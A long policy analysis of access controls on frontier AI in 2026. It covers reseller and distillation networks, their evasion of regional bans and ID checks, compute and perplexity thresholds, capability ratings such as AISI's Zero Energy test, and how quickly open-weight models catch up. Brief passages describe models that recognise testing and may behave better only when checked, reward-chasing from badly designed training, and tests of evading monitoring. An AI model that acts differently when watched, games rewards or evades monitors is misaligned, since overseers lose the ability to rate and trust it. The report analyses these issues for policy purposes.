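Anthropic responds that it is working with the government to admit more organisations at home and abroad. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also gives reasons to treat some foreign applicants differently. The company considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. An honest security firm in Moscow, for example, might have no choice. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police.

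The same argument is much weaker for a water company in Denmark. Its engineers face the same attackers as their American counterparts, and attackers who break into a Danish supplier may be able to reach its American customers. If the US government wants to use these models to protect American networks, it has a practical reason to let trustworthy foreigners use them to repair their own.

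## Do excluded users get in through false accounts and resellers?

Many excluded users do get in. People in China buy access to American models from resellers, usually for much less than the official price, and Chinese AI developers have used the same channels on a far larger scale. In Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the totals for five of those developers add up to about 190 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and the model's answer. Nearly all took place between May and July 2026. Anthropic had seen no such campaign against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted customers could use.

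### What a reseller charges

Chinese developers call the resellers "transfer stations". A transfer station runs a server outside China that forwards its customers' requests to a company such as Anthropic as if they were its own, then returns the answers. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found them operating openly on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, engineers and academics in China said they preferred Anthropic's Claude models to Chinese ones for writing code.

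Resellers usually charge one yuan for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar, a discount of 86 per cent at about seven yuan to the dollar. They can charge so little partly because they collect free trial credit and split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Some also use accounts that fraudsters opened with stolen cards. Few resellers run the whole operation themselves. One firm supplies accounts, another supplies foreign phone numbers, and a third deals with customers, so when a provider bans a batch of accounts, the reseller can replace them within hours.

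This regional ban has made access cheaper for many buyers, so for them it has failed if its purpose was to raise the price. But a reseller can read everything these buyers send and may not give them the model they ordered.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced unofficial resellers through code that researchers had published with their papers. Among papers from two 2024 conferences, the team found 92 projects that used a language model over the internet, and 21 of those used at least one unofficial service. They followed these services to other projects and found 17 services and 187 papers. They then tested three of the services. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official channel and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Of the 24 model listings they checked, 11 failed a test that identifies a model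 from the way it answers. Some buyers therefore still don't have access to the frontier models and don't know it.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the excluded users who get in. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian suggests that some of those users were in China. In one 30-day sweep, Anthropic found about 35 research projects linked to state institutions in hostile countries. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped a weapons programme. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude draft a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic could see the requests but could not tell from the account name who had sent them.

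### The distillation campaigns

Resellers also serve companies that want to train their own models on Claude's answers. OpenAI described the same practice with its own models in a letter to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to the Reuters text in The News, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reach its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026). DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters.

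Eleven days after the letter, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

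In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba didn't immediately respond, according to the Reuters text on Euronext. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, responded that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

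By September, Anthropic was accusing seven developers, including SenseTime. Its figure for Alibaba had grown to 151 million exchanges between May and July, so either the campaign had accelerated sharply after the June letter or Anthropic had since traced more accounts to it. It also reported some new methods:

- Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept copies for training. One of those customers was working with data from a Russian defence agency.
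- MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.
- SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. Their support adds weight to Anthropic's account, which rests mostly on records that outsiders can't inspect. But the agencies were careless with at least one date. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025.

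They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. When a White House adviser made a similar accusation in July, a Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, because Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who complained that officials had shown no evidence. The employee left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was available before the government's order, but even with those days, Moonshot could hardly have built most of K3 from Fable's answers. It could have used them in the last stage of training, which is much shorter.

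China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and promised countermeasures if the United States acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

### Why volume alone doesn't give them away

For the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, the average is

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account.

Anthropic didn't say how long those campaigns lasted. Over three months, 667 exchanges would be about seven a day. The later disclosures allow a fuller comparison:

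| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 282 |

A programmer whose AI agent works through a large project can easily send several hundred requests in a day. Of the campaigns in the table, only Alibaba's busiest day clearly stands out, at one request per account every 100 seconds, day and night. A daily limit low enough to stop the others would also stop many paying customers. (The averages hide differences between accounts, and a few may have been much busier than the rest.)

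Providers therefore have to look for connections between accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Resellers make these connections harder to find by mixing a developer's requests with those of ordinary customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The transcripts SenseTime bought would have been even harder to spot, because they came from people using Claude for their own work.

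### What remains after the account closes

A distiller keeps the answers it has collected even after its accounts are closed. It can train on them for years, and if it publishes the resulting model's weights, anyone can use whatever abilities the model learned.

The main dispute is over how much a model learns this way. Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. If so, this would weaken a regime that restricts particular abilities, since a distiller could get some of them from answers that seem harmless and pass the filters. But Anthropic gives no figures for these claims, and it has a commercial interest in them.

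DeepSeek published a more detailed measurement when it released R1. It trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult school mathematics contest. The same base model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale trial and error instead. MiniMax alone collected 16 times as many exchanges from Claude as DeepSeek used examples from R1. But DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, and Anthropic tries to hide Claude's, so a distiller would probably learn less from each exchange with Claude.

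There is also a fairly strong case that the effect is overstated. A distiller still needs a good model to start from and enough chips to train it, as Anthropic points out when it defends chip controls. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of the number in DeepSeek's own experiment. They can't explain much of the company's progress, although DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI. The April White House memo that accused China of industrial-scale distillation made a limited claim about the copies, warning that they could appear comparable on "select benchmarks", according to ASIS, a security industry association.

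Distillation probably lets a capable developer cheaply and substantially improve the skills it targets. The public evidence doesn't support the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of how Chinese companies build their models.

### What the defences cost

Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026. It now does so when it sees signs of resale or of use from an excluded country, and it bans accounts that fail. The check raises a reseller's costs, but perhaps not by enough. Qian reports that suppliers use forged documents or recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks for them. In a similar trade, for a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes, a scan sold for under $30. If a verified Claude account cost $30 more than an unverified one, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost an extra

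24,000 × $30 = $720,000.

That might ruin a small reseller but would hardly affect a company training a frontier model. People who sell scans of their faces also take a risk, because criminals can reuse the scans to open bank accounts in their names.

Payment checks have similar limits, since a stolen card belongs to a real person with a real address. Ownership checks work better on a subsidiary that discloses its Chinese parent than on a shell company like MiniMax's, which had no obvious link to MiniMax.

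Monitoring has had more success, at least for particular abilities. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff thought an older Claude model and another American company's best model had weaker safeguards, so Zhipu turned to those and could still collect similar material.

Some of these measures also make the product worse for honest users. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes stolen transcripts less useful but also gives honest users less information about how it reached an answer. New customers who connect their own software to Fable 5.1 can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation that led to its reasoning. The three agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong,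 an honest customer gets a worse answer and has no way of knowing it.

Sharing warnings between companies takes fewer resources. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a company that identifies one reseller's network can help others block several distillers. Anthropic says it already passes technical details to other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. But when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second, so companies need to share warnings quickly. The warnings may also expose innocent customers whose requests went through the same network.

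### Who must identify their customers

The identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI are company policies. The closest legal duty in force comes from the November 2026 rule on rented chips, which covers computing power and doesn't require Anthropic to identify Claude users.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. It mainly covered rented computing, so it would have to be extended to cover hosted models.

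Congress has considered narrower measures. In October 2026, members of both parties proposed a bill to develop federal guidance on countering distillation (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to adopt it.

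The best argument for a customer identification law is Zhipu's switch from Fable to models with weaker safeguards. If only one developer checks its customers carefully, it loses some honest ones and the distillers move to its competitors. A law could hold every American provider to the same standard. It would have to cover the cloud companies and other intermediaries that offer the same models, because distillers use those too. It would also make millions of people identify themselves to use a chatbot, and resellers could keep renting other people's identities. Requiring proof of identity only above a certain level of use would be a reasonable compromise, but the averages in the table suggest distillers could stay below that level by opening more accounts.

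The government could punish the distillers directly instead. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects efforts to break up the resale trade to have little effect, because so many ordinary customers pay for it. He thinks penalties on particular companies are more promising. Alibaba, for example, is listed in New York and does business in the United States. But Uren cites a Reuters report that the administration had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By mid-October the administration had still not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The resellers are harder to punish. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services they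 studied.

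## Can a dangerous class of model be defined in advance?

A dangerous class of model can be defined in advance only roughly. A developer knows how much computing power it plans to use before it trains a model, but that figure is a weaker guide to danger every year. Tests of what the model can do are a better guide, but nobody can run them until the model exists. OpenAI has proposed measuring how well the model predicts text, which can be done partway through training. Developers could easily make that number look worse.

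A regime that sets access by model class needs a definition that officials can apply before anyone has done harm. Governments listed the Novichok agents late and still restricted future production, but a late listing does much less to control a model if people have already downloaded or stolen its weights. The earlier officials apply a definition, however, the less anyone knows about the model.

### Counting the operations

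Most existing rules use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Ten thousand H100s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and 290 days to reach 10^26. The main thresholds are:

| Rule | Operations | What crossing the line triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model and report serious incidents | In force |
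| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| US export category ECCN 4E091 | 10^26 | A licence to export the weights of a closed model | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force |

The AI Diffusion Rule created 4E091, an export control classification number (ECCN) for model weights. Exporters use an item's ECCN to determine which rules apply to it. The Diffusion Rule is the only one of the four rules that would have limited who could have a model. The others put duties on the developer but leave it free to choose its customers.

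Outsiders usually estimate the number of operations with a formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the program multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That agrees with the 3 × 10^24 given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty.

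Some models fall much closer to a line. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters per token and trained on 60 tokens for each of them, or 27 trillion in all. The total is then

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25,

which is over the European line and under the American ones. With 38 trillion tokens, the same model would have crossed 10^26. An outsider who underestimates the training data by 30 per cent could therefore put the model in the wrong class.

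A developer such as Anthropic knows how much compute it has used, but regulators have to rely on the figure it reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check that figure, or to tell whether a developer has got round a threshold, for example by distilling a large model into a small one.

### Why some people would lower the line and others raise it

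Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that number.

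This is awkward for California's law and for New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same figure. But Kaplan said "most", and Nesov points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Better training methods explain much of the change. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 after

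ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years,

or about 15 months. After three years it will take 10^26 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23, about a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V3. The White House adopted the 10^26 figure in October 2023, so on this estimate the line has already lost that much of its original meaning.

The rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so the tenfold drop would take between 7 and 25 months. The calculation also assumes that the rate is the same for dangerous abilities as for those measured by ordinary benchmarks, which may not be true.

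If training a model to a given level of capability keeps taking less compute, a compute threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall. Yet some people want to raise the European threshold to 10^26, because the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months and the threshold covers more models each year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also predicts that thresholds will rise so that they affect only a few frontier systems. Both sides can be right, because they want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to follow the leading developers has to rise as those developers use more compute, so it can't also mark a fixed level of danger for long.

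Proposals for an international treaty differ widely on where to draw the line. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, of which four specify compute limits. The thresholds for their outright bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. A low threshold is also hard to enforce. The draft treaty that bans training above 10^24 operations would monitor it from 10^22, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. That many H100s fit in two servers, so inspectors would have to keep track of very small data centres. *The Closing Window* concludes that controls based on compute would probably become infeasible if methods improved until training needed only one consumer graphics card.

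Developers can also add capability after training, for example by having the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or reason about it for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that spends more computing on each answer. None of the thresholds the paper surveys includes that later computing. A missile maker can similarly extend a missile's range by fitting a lighter warhead, but the missile regime classifies missiles by the range they could achieve.

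Defenders of compute thresholds reply that they meant them only as a first filter. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's bill, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that compute is an indirect proxy but defends it because it is objective and lets regulators step in early. It recommends using capability tests to adjust the threshold over time. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a full vote in parliament, though the law gives no formula for setting a new one.

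This reply works well against the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, since later tests can clear them. It is weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold may never get the later tests. The threshold for a first filter therefore needs to be low. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect his own company more than most of its rivals.

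### Rating what a model can do

Developers' safety frameworks try to define danger more directly, by naming in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon. To test for this, evaluators might have novices attempt a simulated version of the work with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed.

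OpenAI's top rating is "Critical". In cybersecurity, this means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model in November. The rating describes what the model can do without its safeguards, and OpenAI released the model with those safeguards in place.

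The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested the model just before the launch on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building the network with a security firm and had left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were Critical.

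These results depended heavily on how long AISI let the models work. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. If AISI had stopped every attempt after five hours, the model would have scored zero out of 12. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have turned at least six of its 11 successes into failures. A model may therefore fail a test only because the testers stopped it too soon, and an attacker with more money or patience might let it run longer.

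Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had no security team watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder within 15 hours.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic compared four recent Claude models, and the strongest, Fable 5.2, scored highest for this awareness. A model that behaves differently when tested could get the wrong rating however long the testers work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role policymakers expect them to play.

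Developers usually rate their own models. OpenAI defined the Critical rating, applied it to its own model and chose the safeguards. AISI tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to require a test or overrule a rating. OpenAI gave its own model the most serious rating, so this case is not evidence that developers hide dangerous abilities, though a company with weaker safeguards would have more reason to hide them.

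Even a fair rating comes late. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so OpenAI could have had the results before it launched the model, but the public got them on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. By the time anyone can test a model, its weights exist, so someone could steal them, and the developer's staff may already be using it. In November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored well above any it had released.

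Tests become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, once a standard exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Because the exam contains errors, the highest honest score is about 93 per cent, so it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain a useful test for much longer. Two models have now solved it on every attempt. AISI can still compare models by how long they take, but it will need a harder network to find out what the next ones can do.

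### Limits based on predicting text

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. Researchers measure how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. They take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and calculate

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p).

Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

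On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity scores since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and cross each limit only once they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as confidence in safety grew (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

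Perplexity has advantages as a definition because it summarises general ability in one number, is available before the later stages of training, and doesn't reach its limit as quickly as an exam score. But nobody knows which abilities appear at which perplexity. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

OpenAI may reach that range soon. Its best internal model scored 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, the score would fall to 0.70 in about two and a half months, and at the older rate in almost a year and a half. Developers who want to agree on a limit at 0.70 may therefore have until about February 2027.

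Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. One reason is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for successful answers. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
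| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. This is Kaplan's best argument, because the figures come from OpenAI's own models.

He also argues that developers could easily manipulate the measure. A company could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly on a different task, so that the loss looks worse while the finished product stays as good. This would cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To look weaker on a capability index, by contrast, it would have to make the product worse or cheat on the tests.

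*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme way to evade such a limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have to read the company's training code and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the proposal because they expect people to notice the worst abuses and tighten the standard.

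Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 6, the one that splits it into 10 tokens scores 0.6 per token and the one that splits it into 15 scores 0.4. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, and the two companies' published figures aren't on the same scale. Claude 1, from March 2023, scored 0.313 on Anthropic's measure, so a limit of 0.70 that ignored the difference would rule out every Claude model ever released. Developers could fix most of this by using the same test text and dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare the text.

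Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. In Anthropic's automated checks, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better only during the checks. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

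He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research the models do themselves. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and test unreleased models. Together, these measures would give a much fuller picture than one number, but they will sometimes disagree, as they did for GPT-4.5 and o3. Someone will then have to decide which class a model belongs in.

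### One model in two classes

AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards for its tests, and it states that the results don't describe the model as the public uses it. With the safeguards on, the model might have refused to attack the network. The same weights could therefore belong in the most dangerous class during the test and in a much lower one when customers use them. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which differ only in their safeguards, could also belong in different classes.

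Training compute and perplexity can't distinguish a model with filters from the same model without them, because filters added around a model don't change its training. A category like 4E091, which is meant to protect weights, should treat both versions alike, since a thief who steals the weights doesn't get the filters. But decisions about who may use a hosted model depend on the difference between the versions, which only tests with the safeguards switched on can measure.

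A regulator could reasonably give each model two ratings. The first would cover the bare weights and determine how securely the developer must store them. The second would cover each version that customers can use and determine who may have access to it. The first rating would need updating when someone found a better way to use the model. The second could change quickly, because it depends on filters that the developer can adjust and users can learn to bypass.

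## How long before the same capability is available elsewhere?

In 2026, abilities that first appeared in the best closed models usually reached open-weight models within two to seven months. A tier is useful only during that time, because the people it excludes can then get the same help from another supplier. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because deleting the original file doesn't affect their copies.

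### Why one estimate is three months and another six

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before an open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first matched its score, using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The paper also tracks the gap after release, when it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December it was 93 days, or about three months.

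Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity is longer, at six to seven months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 16 October 2026) compares models on an index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), scored 160, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 roughly matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

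Timing explains part of the difference between the two estimates. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, when it was only four or five months behind, and Moonshot hadn't yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro when Epoch AI made its comparison. But open models also seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. According to The Decoder, K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. The US models took full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so on none.

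The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. This is plausible because filters on American models make answers about hacking harder to collect than answers about ordinary programming.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so estimates that rely on public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

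Raschka also counts from the day the public could use a closed model. For judging a trusted access programme, the count should start when the first approved customers got access, which may be months earlier.

### Seven months from April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. If open models were six to seven months behind, one with similar hacking skills should have appeared between 7 October and 7 November. The main releases were:

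| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 approved organisations | 165 on Epoch AI's index |
| April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's customers | 162 |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Anyone with the hardware | 160 |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with the hardware | Similar to Mythos 5 in AISI's tests |

The prediction was about right. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks and neither completed AISI's hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June, after Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably matched a model at least as good as Preview. Kimi's weights came out 211 days, or just under seven months, after Anthropic announced Preview.

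An earlier date is also defensible. On 29 September, Anthropic's own researchers wrote that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as their example (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Epoch AI's index still puts GLM-5.3 five points behind. The restriction therefore gained between four and seven months, depending on how close a match has to be. Before it released the Mythos models more widely, Anthropic had estimated its lead over open models at six to 18 months, according to eWeek's *Anthropic May Open Mythos Cyber AI to the Public Within Weeks*. The actual lead was at the bottom of that range or below it.

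Anthropic's lead over its closest American rival was much shorter. In April, the Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that same month, and Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed to its results on a range of cyber benchmarks, which were similar to those of Anthropic's model. GPT-5.5 undermined the restriction less than an open-weight release would have, because OpenAI could still monitor its customers and block dangerous requests. If OpenAI had chosen weaker safeguards, Anthropic's vetting would have achieved little after the first few weeks.

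### What defenders did with the head start

The case for giving defenders access first is that repairing a flaw protects against every attacker, including those who get the same model later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, describes the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier as time to prepare. AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

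Fasano and colleagues say that members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for approved defenders, used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. To repair 10,000 of them before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, software makers would have had to fix

10,000 / 211 ≈ 47 a day.

The 10,000 flaws have been found but not necessarily fixed. Someone has to write each fix, check that it doesn't break anything and get users to install it. Much of that work falls to volunteers who maintain free software. According to Just Security, Anthropic gave open-source security organisations $4 million to help. That would be $400 per flaw if they had to deal with all 10,000.

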